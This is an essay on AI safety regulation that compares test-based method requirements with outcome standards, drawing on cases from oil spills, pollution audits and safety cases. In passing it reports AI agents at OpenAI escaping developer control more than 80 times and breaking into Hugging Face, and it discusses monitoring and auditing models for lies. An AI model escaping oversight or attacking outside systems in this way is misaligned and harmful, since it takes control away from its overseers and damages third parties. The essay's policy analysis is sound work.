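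Defenders of method requirements can argue that requiring even a weak test has benefits. A company that has to test must keep records and employ people who know how to test. Every company must also spend at least what the rule requires, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage against competitors that would rather skip testing.

The evidence is strongest for keeping records. In an early red-teaming exercise, the organisers released all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models with them. Surviving records also made the Hugging Face investigation possible.

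Some evidence suggests that routine arrangements also help. The researchers at OpenAI lost time because they had to arrange access after the attack, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that doing so in advance would speed up such investigations. But the good results came from skilled testers, and a rule that anyone could satisfy with an hour of untrained testing might not create many skilled jobs.

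The claim about spending has only indirect support. Companies do become less open when they aren't required to stay open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Five of the largest developers scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. If they are right, a law that raised the minimum would probably lead these companies to disclose more. However, the index measures openness, and a company could publish more without spending more on safety.

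A weak requirement can also do harm by falsely reassuring people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI tests, warns that developers may present a complete report as proof of a good test. Under its scoring, a careless evaluation with every field filled in would score higher than a rigorous one with missing fields.

### Three conditions for a useful method requirement

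The double-hull requirement had three advantages that the spill-response plans lacked. A second hull reduced spills through a physical effect that did not change from year to year, an inspector could check for it directly, and a shipowner could hardly comply without reducing the risk.

| Requirement | Is the link to harm stable? | Can an inspector check it? | Is it hard to do emptily? |
|---|---|---|---|
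| Fit a double hull | Yes | Yes | Yes, though tank layout matters |
| Write a spill-response plan | Only if the plan would work | The document, but rarely the capacity | No |
| Red-team a model | It weakens unless testers keep up with new models | That it happened, but not easily how well | No |
| Disclose the system prompt | No, models follow it unevenly | Yes, with access to the live system | No |
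| Give outsiders 20 business days | Only if they are skilled and the developer acts on what they find | Yes | Partly |

A rule can fail one condition and meet the others. Security checklists often contain items that are easy to check, but a company can complete every item and still have a weakness the list doesn't cover. Corrosion protection for steel pipes, discussed earlier, meets all three conditions because the chemistry is stable and an inspector can measure the current.

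The last row of the table is more promising than the two above it, because officials can count days. But a developer could provide 20 days of access over a slow, shared connection, so the rule would also have to specify the kind of access. Goyal and colleagues ran experiments that could help a regulator choose. They trained small AI models to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had.

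Access to a model's internals mattered most for detecting a developer that had replaced the model's real answers with others. Extra questions and computing power helped more than this access in measuring whether a model treated two groups of people differently. To catch a language model's lies, the auditor needed only the first level of access to the model's internal layers, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from training.

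The first two experiments used small models that the researchers built themselves, so the results may not hold for frontier systems. But a regulator could repeat such experiments on larger models before deciding what access to require, much as engineers calculated the oil loss from different tank layouts.

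## Which kind of rule is harder to satisfy on paper?

For the most serious AI risks, a method requirement would be harder for a developer to fake than an outcome standard, but easier to obey without making anyone safer. Which weakness does more damage depends mostly on how often a regulator would catch a developer that falsely claimed its models were safe.

### Faking a test and faking safety

If a law required developers to run the trial in which novices use a model to plan a biological attack, a developer that skipped it would have to invent participants, payments, transcripts and scores to hide this, and rely on its staff to keep quiet. An inspector could expose the deception by asking to speak to three of the novices, without knowing any biology or judging the results.

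Suppose the law instead requires a developer to keep the yearly chance that its models enable such an attack below one in a million. The developer has to claim that it meets this limit and support the claim with evidence it chose, and it may not have to make any of that evidence up. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and a developer that wanted the model to look weak could truthfully cite the lowest.

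A regulator would struggle to prove the developer's claim false. Years without an attack are weak evidence, because attacks are rare. An attack would be strong evidence, but by then the rule would have failed to prevent it. Prosecutors would also have to show that the developer had lied and not just made a mistake. SB 53's ban on misleading statements, for example, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

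In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Records could confirm or refute these allegations because they concern what OpenAI did. A claim that OpenAI's models were riskier than it had admitted would be much harder to settle.

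The state has also had difficulty getting the records. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the office says it still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

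California had one advantage that it would lack in the biological case, which is that Hugging Face noticed the break-in.

### Obeying the rule without reducing the risk

A developer cannot satisfy a true outcome standard only on paper. If its models are still too dangerous, it has broken the rule, whether or not anybody finds out. Under a method requirement, it can comply in full and change nothing. For example, it can run a test that no longer reveals much, or file alarming results and release the model anyway.

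An outcome standard loses this advantage if the regulator judges the outcome by a fixed test, as happened with the truck engines. A legislature that wants an outcome standard for catastrophic AI risk must therefore either name a test, which invites ineffective compliance, or rely on claims of safety that are hard to check.

### A constructed example

This example and its figures are invented. One developer's models create 100 units of risk a year if the developer does nothing. Costs and penalties are in millions of dollars.

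- Real safety work costs 10 a year and removes 90 percent of the risk.
- A test that the law could require costs 3 a year. It removes 60 percent of the risk in the first year, because the developer fixes what it finds, and half as much in each later year.
- The penalty for breaking either rule is 40.
- The regulator catches a skipped test half the time, and a false claim of safety with probability *q*.

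The developer cares only about money. Under the method requirement, skipping the test would save 3 but bring an expected penalty of 20, so the developer runs the test. It does nothing more, because the rule gives it no reason to.

Under the outcome standard, a false claim of safety brings an expected penalty of 40*q*. The developer does the real work, which costs 10, only if 40*q* exceeds 10, so *q* must be above 0.25. The table shows the remaining risk each year.

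| Rule | What the developer does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method requirement | Runs the test | 40 | 70 | 85 | 195 |
| Outcome standard, *q* = 0.05 | Falsely claims to be safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Outcome standard, *q* = 0.3 | Does the real work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

If the regulator catches only 5 percent of false claims, even a badly outdated test is better than the outcome standard. If it catches 30 percent, the outcome standard is better than even a brand-new test. This sharp reversal comes from assuming that the developer does either all the real work or none. Real companies would probably respond more gradually.

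### What changes the ranking

A legislature will not know *q* exactly. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that *q* is above 0.25. On average, the outcome standard would remove 270*p* units of risk over the three years and the method requirement would remove 105, so the outcome standard does better if *p* is above about 39 percent. If the regulator replaced the test every year, so that the test always removed 60 percent of the risk, *p* would have to be above about 67 percent.

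Higher penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. At *q* = 0.05, the developer would do the real work if the penalty were above 200, although a regulator cannot collect more than the developer has. Low penalties weaken both rules, but the outcome standard fails first as penalties fall. At *q* = 0.3, the developer would do the real work only if the penalty were above about 33, but would run the test if it were above 6.

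Actual penalties may be lower than that. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In the example, this would not be enough to make the developer run even the test, unless skipping it counted as at least seven violations. In the OpenAI case, California is asking for $2,500 per defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The state also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from misconduct, which could matter much more.

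The regulator may also wrongly penalise developers that did the real work, with probability *f*. The real work then reduces the expected penalty by only 40(*q* − *f*). If *q* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.1, the reduction is 8, which is less than the work costs, so the developer makes the false claim. If the regulator cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones, penalising more of both does not strengthen the incentive to do the real work.

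Finally, a developer might use the test to avoid getting caught. Suppose that at *q* = 0.3 it could run the same test for 3, present the result as proof of safety, and so reduce its chance of getting caught to 0.1. The total expected cost would be 7, less than the 10 for the real work, so the developer would run only the test. The risk would be as high as under the method requirement, but the public would believe it had a stricter rule.

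For AI, *q* probably varies with the kind of harm. It may be fairly high when agents break into other companies, because the victims have a reason to investigate, and it is likely very low when a model makes biological attacks slightly easier. The same legislature could reasonably prefer an outcome standard for break-ins and a method requirement for biological risk.

### A developer that would do the work anyway

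Some developers take safety seriously without a law, and an outdated method requirement can make their safety work less effective. Suppose a conscientious developer in the example has 10 a year to spend on safety. Under the outcome standard, it does the real safety work and leaves 10 units of risk a year, or 30 in total, whatever *q* is.

Under the method requirement, the developer must spend 3 on the test, which leaves 7 for its own work. If the risk removed by that work is proportional to spending, the work removes 63 percent of the risk, and the test removes its usual share of the rest. About 15, 26 and 31 units of risk remain in the three years, a total of 72. For this developer, the method requirement more than doubles the risk.

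This is another reason for a legislature to consider who it is regulating. At *q* = 0.05, the outcome standard would work better than the method requirement only if more than about 71 percent of otherwise similar developers were conscientious.

Assuming a fixed budget overstates the effect if the developer can hire more people. Frontier developers have a lot of money, but they have limited time before a release and few people with the right skills. In 2024, Anthropic objected to a proposed 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents in a Californian bill, saying that such a short deadline was more likely to distract the people responding to an incident than to help.

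The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, makes a broader version of the argument. It objected that SB 53 would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection has weakened since July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations.

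### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would begin with general principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI "to an acceptable level", which is a vague outcome standard. Regulators and independent third parties would supervise developers closely, and some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently hire people able to judge whether a developer's approach is good enough. The requirements would become more specific as experts agreed on what works.

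They wrote this in 2024, based on seven assumptions, and said a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them proved wrong. Most of the assumptions still look sound in late 2026.

| Assumption | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Sound: METR could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Many safety practices are still new | Mostly sound, though a law could already specify some, such as keeping logs |
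| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Partly sound: a METR researcher found weaknesses that Anthropic had missed, but needed Anthropic's permission to look |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Sound |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Sound: California says it cannot get full answers from OpenAI |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Unproven, and central to the argument |
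| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Sound for the largest developers |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI itself called for a specific method requirement, asking California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This suggests that at least one practice is mature enough to write into law, although a developer could still monitor badly.

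Schuett and colleagues concede that it is unclear which approach the incentive problem favours, since companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may also follow a rule only on paper. The constructed example suggests that the answer depends on how well regulators can detect such behaviour. This is a problem for their argument that developers should work out the methods because regulators lack information, since the same lack of information makes it hard to catch developers who choose poor methods.

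Their answer is the close supervision, which depends on the sixth assumption, that it is much easier to judge whether a safety practice is adequate than to specify one. That is often true, but federal officials only had to judge five oil companies' spill-response plans for the Gulf of Mexico, and they approved them even though some discussed protecting walruses, which don't live there.

In Schuett and colleagues' account, American nuclear regulation started with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and moved towards principles later. An opponent could also use this history to argue that writing and enforcing simple rules gives a regulator the experience it needs to judge complicated claims. Schuett and colleagues could reply that nuclear regulators had in-house experts from the start, and that early rules for AI might discourage developers from inventing something better.

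The American state laws have followed only part of this advice. They are worded generally, as Schuett and colleagues recommended, but they include no principle that risk must be acceptable and provide for little close supervision. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, will mainly check whether developers follow their own documents.

### SB 1047 and the case for punishing harm

California debated this choice in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. As of July, the bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to write safety protocols with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency would have written guidance, and the state could have sued for large penalties before anyone was harmed.

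Anthropic (2024) objected to this in a letter to a committee chair on 23 July. It wanted the bill to stop "deciding what measures companies should take" and focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". It argued that safety practices were still a subject of original research, so the state could easily be wrong about what works. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It also feared that detailed requirements could lock the industry into poor practices.

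Anthropic's letter called for a law that regulated more than outcomes. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it, but each company would decide what went into it. Before any harm, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a good protocol might therefore escape liability even if its model had contributed to the catastrophe.

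A rule can combine a management requirement with liability for harm that careless planning helps to cause. Anthropic argued that the liability would make developers use their specialised knowledge, and that people who doubt the danger could choose not to prepare for it, "at their own peril".

The risk falls mostly on people other than the developer. Suppose that a developer that does no safety work has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and that investigators could trace the catastrophe to it half the time. If courts never penalise developers that did the real work, the threat of a penalty would justify spending 10 on that work only if the penalty were above 20,000, which is 500 times the penalty in the constructed example. If the units are millions of dollars, that is $20 billion. A very large company might be able to pay that, but a smaller one could not, so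 most of the penalty would not deter it.

Comparing a developer's protocol with best practice also assumes that best practice is good. If every company ran the same weak tests, each could show that it matched the others. Anthropic expected better practices to emerge as companies experimented, and some have, but that gives little protection if a catastrophe happens first.

The legislature amended SB 1047 in August, dropping the new agency and narrowing enforcement before harm, and Anthropic gave the bill cautious support, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes. In its follow-up letter, Anthropic (2024) still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred.

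*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarises the final version as requiring developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages for harm that resulted from a breach. "Reasonable care" concerns how a developer behaves, so a careful developer whose model still caused a disaster would have complied. New York's repealed ban was stricter in this respect because it applied to the risk that the release created.

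SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down, the "kill switch" that Steptoe lists among California's early proposals. This is one of the better method requirements, because an inspector can ask for a demonstration and a switch that works this year will probably do much the same next year. It would not help with stolen weights or a model that anyone can download, and somebody has to know when to use it. OpenAI realised a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended that its agents had probably carried it out, so a shutdown capability alone would not have stopped it.

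Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The following year, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. The new law, like Anthropic's 2024 proposal, makes developers publish and follow their own frameworks and prohibits false statements about the risks. It also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic had suggested in place of 72 hours. But SB 53 creates no liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic had called that liability the core of its proposal, and it was supposed to give developers a reason to plan well.

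### Standards set by the government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set enforceable safety standards. ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It says that all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

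The claim about existing law is right for the American state laws but too strong for Europe, where the AI Office can object to the criteria a signatory of the EU Code uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable.

ARI sets out six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers alone must not set the standards.
- The standards must be mandatory, and the government must have the final say over them.
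- Developers must test and red-team models before release, and add adequate safeguards if the models have dangerous capabilities.
- There must be a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases.
- Independent assessors must check that developers meet the standards.
- Federal law should override state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

ARI calls its approach "rules-based", mainly meaning that the government should set the terms in advance and apply them predictably. The label does not imply a preference for method requirements, since the testing duty is a method requirement but the demand for adequate safeguards concerns the result. ARI points out that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. It regards this as a de facto licensing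 scheme and wants a defined procedure that does not depend on political whims.

In the constructed example, ARI's approach could improve either rule. Government experts could replace the test every year, which would reduce the risk over three years from 195 units to 120. Independent checks could also raise *q*. ARI expects the government to do the checking at first, because a market of private assessors does not yet exist. It also wants the government to keep the power to act if private assessors fail.

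The government may not be able to do all this. It would need to write good standards for a field where tests can become uninformative within months, hire people who understand them, and revise them faster than agencies usually do. If it failed, developers would follow an outdated official standard and could point to the government's approval when something went wrong. ARI would have the regulator draw on developers' expertise without giving them control. This would help it write the standards but make it depend on the companies it supervises. The best argument for ARI's side is that letting developers write their own standards has the same weakness, because a regulator that cannot write a decent standard is also unlikely to notice when a developer's standard is poor.

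### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should apply to companies rather than particular models. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. Banking and insurance regulators often take this approach because risky products in those industries change quickly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of the problem with regulating models is OpenAI's o1, which came out shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Observers had expected the next leap to come from a much larger model, but o1 improved mainly by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold.

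Counting the computing power also gets harder as training methods change. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to restart a failed run. If AI systems discover a more efficient design, the regulator would have to decide whether the computing power used to find it counts towards the next model. Developers could answer these questions in whatever way kept a model just below the threshold, which would be another form of paper compliance.

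A company's total spending is harder to manipulate in this way, though a regulator would have to include its subsidiaries' spending. Regulating the company can also cover dangers that a rule about released models misses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a test required before release could have come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan give other examples, such as how a developer protects its research secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage important systems.

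They do not say which safety requirements the law should impose, and their proposal fits either a method requirement or an outcome standard. They think the most important task for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Supervisors who see the whole company might well catch more false claims, since they could compare its public statements with its internal records.

A law that regulates a company's procedures may produce those procedures without the safety they are meant to provide, as happened with the oil companies' spill-response plans. A spending threshold would also miss small companies that train dangerous biological models.

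California already mixes the two approaches, since SB 53's heaviest duties depend on both the computing power used to develop a model and the developer's revenue. The law also covers some activity inside the company. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

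## Can the two kinds of rule be combined to make paper compliance harder?

A legislature can combine the two by using method requirements to produce the evidence that an outcome standard needs. A developer that has to keep records and let outsiders read them will find it harder to make false claims about its models' safety. Other combinations have the developer write its own plan or argument for safety, and whether those reduce risk depends largely on who checks what the developer writes.

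### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

The best evidence about management requirements comes from American factories. During the 1990s, 14 states began requiring manufacturers to track their use of certain toxic chemicals and identify ways to use and release less. A plant could comply on paper by writing a plan and concluding that no change was worthwhile.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some under these laws and some not. Plants under the laws cut their total toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that, in an earlier version of the analysis, plants under the laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. The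 advantage appears to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. This makes sense if planning mainly helps a plant find savings it had overlooked, because the plant would find most of them in the first few rounds.

The laws may not have caused all of the improvement. In a review of *Leveraging the Private Sector*, Speir points out that the 14 states had lower releases even before the laws took effect. Bennear compared changes over time, so a lower starting point would not by itself produce her result, but plants in those states may already have been reducing releases faster than plants elsewhere.

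Plants also reported their own releases. A working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that began measuring more carefully might report more pollution even if its emissions fell.

Other schemes that rely on planning have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of about 3,200 facilities, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those facilities reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. In a voluntary programme for metal finishers, more than 300 firms cut their environmental impact, but many of the improvements came before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the results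 are too small and unreliable for such schemes to be the main way to protect the environment.

Managers' attitudes may matter more than their plans. Robert Kagan, a researcher at Berkeley, sorted the managers of 14 pulp mills by how committed they were to the environment. Speir reports that the mills with the most committed managers released a quarter to a third as much water pollution as those with reluctant ones. But the industry's largest improvements came when governments tightened their limits. A law can require a plan much more easily than it can require commitment, so there is a good case for combining the plan with a limit.

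### Plans for AI developers

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, propose management requirements for AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep cars on a road already mapped. AI has too many uses, which change too quickly, for a regulator to anticipate them all. Management requirements are more like a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects people only if somebody holds it.

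Under their proposal, a company would document what its AI system is for and how it might fail. It would add safeguards, check whether they worked, correct them and start again, a cycle that engineers call plan-do-check-act. Regulators could read the documents and information about training, and outside auditors could examine the company's procedures. A company with a bad record might face more frequent monitoring or need the regulator to approve its plan. Coglianese and Crum would still allow specific rules where the right response is obvious. For example, a chatbot might have to give a crisis line number to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

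They think this could have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not tell what she was. An outside reviewer might have asked the company to do more testing at night. But the car also carried a human driver who was supposed to take over in an emergency, and she was allegedly watching television on her phone. A plan could have accurately listed a human driver as a safeguard, and that safeguard would still have failed.

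Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may "go through the motions", so they argue that some form of auditing is necessary. They also cite evidence that planning rules can work, including a fall in foodborne illness after the US government required safety plans from juice producers. But researchers could check whether that rule had worked because illness from juice is far more common than an AI catastrophe.

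A company can also weaken its plan. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

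Anthropic published the change, so there was no false record. A developer under the planning rule could have made the same change openly and complied with the rule both before and after. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so the change did not test that law directly. But SB 53 would let a developer openly remove a similar promise from its framework.

A reasonable argument for Anthropic's change is that one company's pause may achieve little if its competitors continue. The same argument supports a legal limit that applies to all companies. A law could also make it harder to weaken a plan, for example by requiring the regulator's approval for any change that lowers a safety threshold, while letting stricter changes take effect immediately.

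### Safety cases

A safety case goes further than a plan because the developer has to argue that it has achieved a result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The developer of a model that might help with biological weapons could fill them in like this.

| Part | What the developer provides | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The level of safety it claims | The model adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack |
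| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | Novices cannot plan a workable weapon with the model, and filters block more expert questions |
| Evidence | Support for each claim | Results of the novice trial and reports from red-teamers |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | People use the model only through the developer's servers, with the filters on |

The developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or the company's board decides whether to go ahead. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, some regulators must approve a safety case before they license a facility.

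In a safety case, a developer has to justify its own rules. Under SB 53, a developer can set a threshold for dangerous capabilities and comply by following it. A safety case would also require it to explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough. The case expires when its assumptions stop being true. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. After that year, the developer would have to write a new case.

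They prefer safety cases to precise rules under conditions that overlap with the assumptions behind Schuett and colleagues' case for general principles. One shared condition is that developers know much more than regulators. They also consider whether rules are slow to change, whether the risk is high and whether the law covers only a few developers. They think most of these conditions are likely to hold for frontier AI, but are less sure about the size of the risk, because experts disagree about it.

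Buhl and colleagues do not claim that safety cases are harder to game. Precise rules can leave loopholes, but reviewing a safety case requires judgement, so a poor one may pass. Outsiders may also find a safety case harder to scrutinise than a published rule, because it is long, technical and partly secret. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are.

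A safety case can also claim a lower risk than any argument could support. In the one that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the yearly risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000 a year. That possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. The reviewers' most important task is therefore to look for mistakes in the argument, since a more precise calculation would hardly change the total.

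### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official investigation, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers and had become essentially a paperwork exercise. Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, but had presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

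The Nimrod's safety case had the structure Buhl and colleagues recommend, including an outside reviewer. It failed because nobody did the difficult parts. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them short and easy to understand, and calling them "risk cases" to discourage complacency.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. A regulator could apply this to AI by paying a separate team to write the case against release and requiring the developer to answer it. In the biological example, the developer's case might rely on a trial with novices, while the separate team might retrain the model, disguise the questions they ask it or recruit trained biologists.

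In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that the law require a safety case before frontier training runs continue. A rule at this stage could cover dangers that arise before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But it would be hard to apply, because the developer would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. By the time a reviewer objected, the company might also have spent a great deal on the run, which would put the reviewer under pressure to accept a weak argument.

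### A legal duty with replaceable standards

European product laws such as the AI Act set general requirements, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write the technical details of how to meet them. Experts sent by the organisations' national members draft each standard in committees. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

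A company that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it meets the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use a different method, but it must then prove that method is good enough. Cautious companies can therefore treat the standard as a method requirement, while others can look for a better method. The standards bodies can replace an outdated standard without a change to the law.

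Companies strongly influence these standards because they employ many of the experts and can afford to send them to meetings for years. Their participation gives the committees knowledge that officials lack, but it also lets the industry help decide how much safety is enough. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to produce an adequate text. For frontier models, the Code of Practice serves in place of standards for now.

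Under this design, paper compliance would mean following a standard that no longer reduces the risk. The presumption can make this problem worse, because an official would have to prove that a company had broken the law even though it had followed the approved standard. As a remedy, the presumption could expire after a year unless the Commission renewed it. Companies that wanted legal certainty would then have a reason to help revise the standard quickly, instead of benefiting from delay.

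A company can also lie about following a standard. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and employees hid the industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. EU law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years.

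The AI Act does not require frontier developers to hire a certifier, but it lets the Commission evaluate their models itself. That power would be more useful if developers did not know in advance what the Commission would test.

### Who should choose and pay the checker?

California has considered giving private organisations a larger role. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have proposed its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, and the attorney general would have judged the plan. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The original version of AB 1405, another 2025 bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors.

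The original SB 813 would have let a private body define an acceptable level of risk, subject to the state's approval. If developers could choose among several such bodies and paid for certification, the bodies would have a reason to be lenient. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly certifying a dangerous model. A developer that tried all five would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one certificate, if their mistakes were independent. If the state assigned one body at random, the chance would stay at 20 percent. A wrong certificate is more harmful if it comes with legal protection, because the developer's liability is then weaker too.

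The best evidence on this comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

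A regulator could use the same arrangement for AI, with developers paying into the fund. However, the Gujarat experiment depended on repeating a measurement, and nobody can recheck the yearly chance of a biological attack that way. A second team could still repeat a novice trial or a red-teaming exercise, which would expose careless testers even if it did not show the true risk.

Another option is for the checker to pay when something goes wrong. Speir recounts how the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began requiring inspections after a boiler explosion on a steamboat killed more than 1,200 people in 1865. The company had to pay for explosions, so it had a reason to inspect carefully. It also studied how to build safer boilers. Today almost every American state requires periodic boiler inspections.

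The approach has worked less well for other risks. When the federal government required owners of underground storage tanks to have insurance or other financial backing, large firms insured themselves and small ones said they could not afford coverage, so the states set up funds to pay. In a voluntary scheme for chemical risks, insurers refused to promise lower premiums because the risk was too ambiguous. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn what made them dangerous, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no comparable record and might not have enough money to pay a claim.

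Outside evaluators could also work inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to using them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR's 11-week stay at Anthropic, already under way by then, showed that such access is valuable but that a pledge has limits, since Anthropic could still redact much of the evidence.

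Developers could comply with their pledges while giving evaluators little more than desk space. A law could let a developer remove trade secrets from the public report but require the evaluators to give the regulator everything. It could also bar the developer from choosing or dismissing the evaluators.

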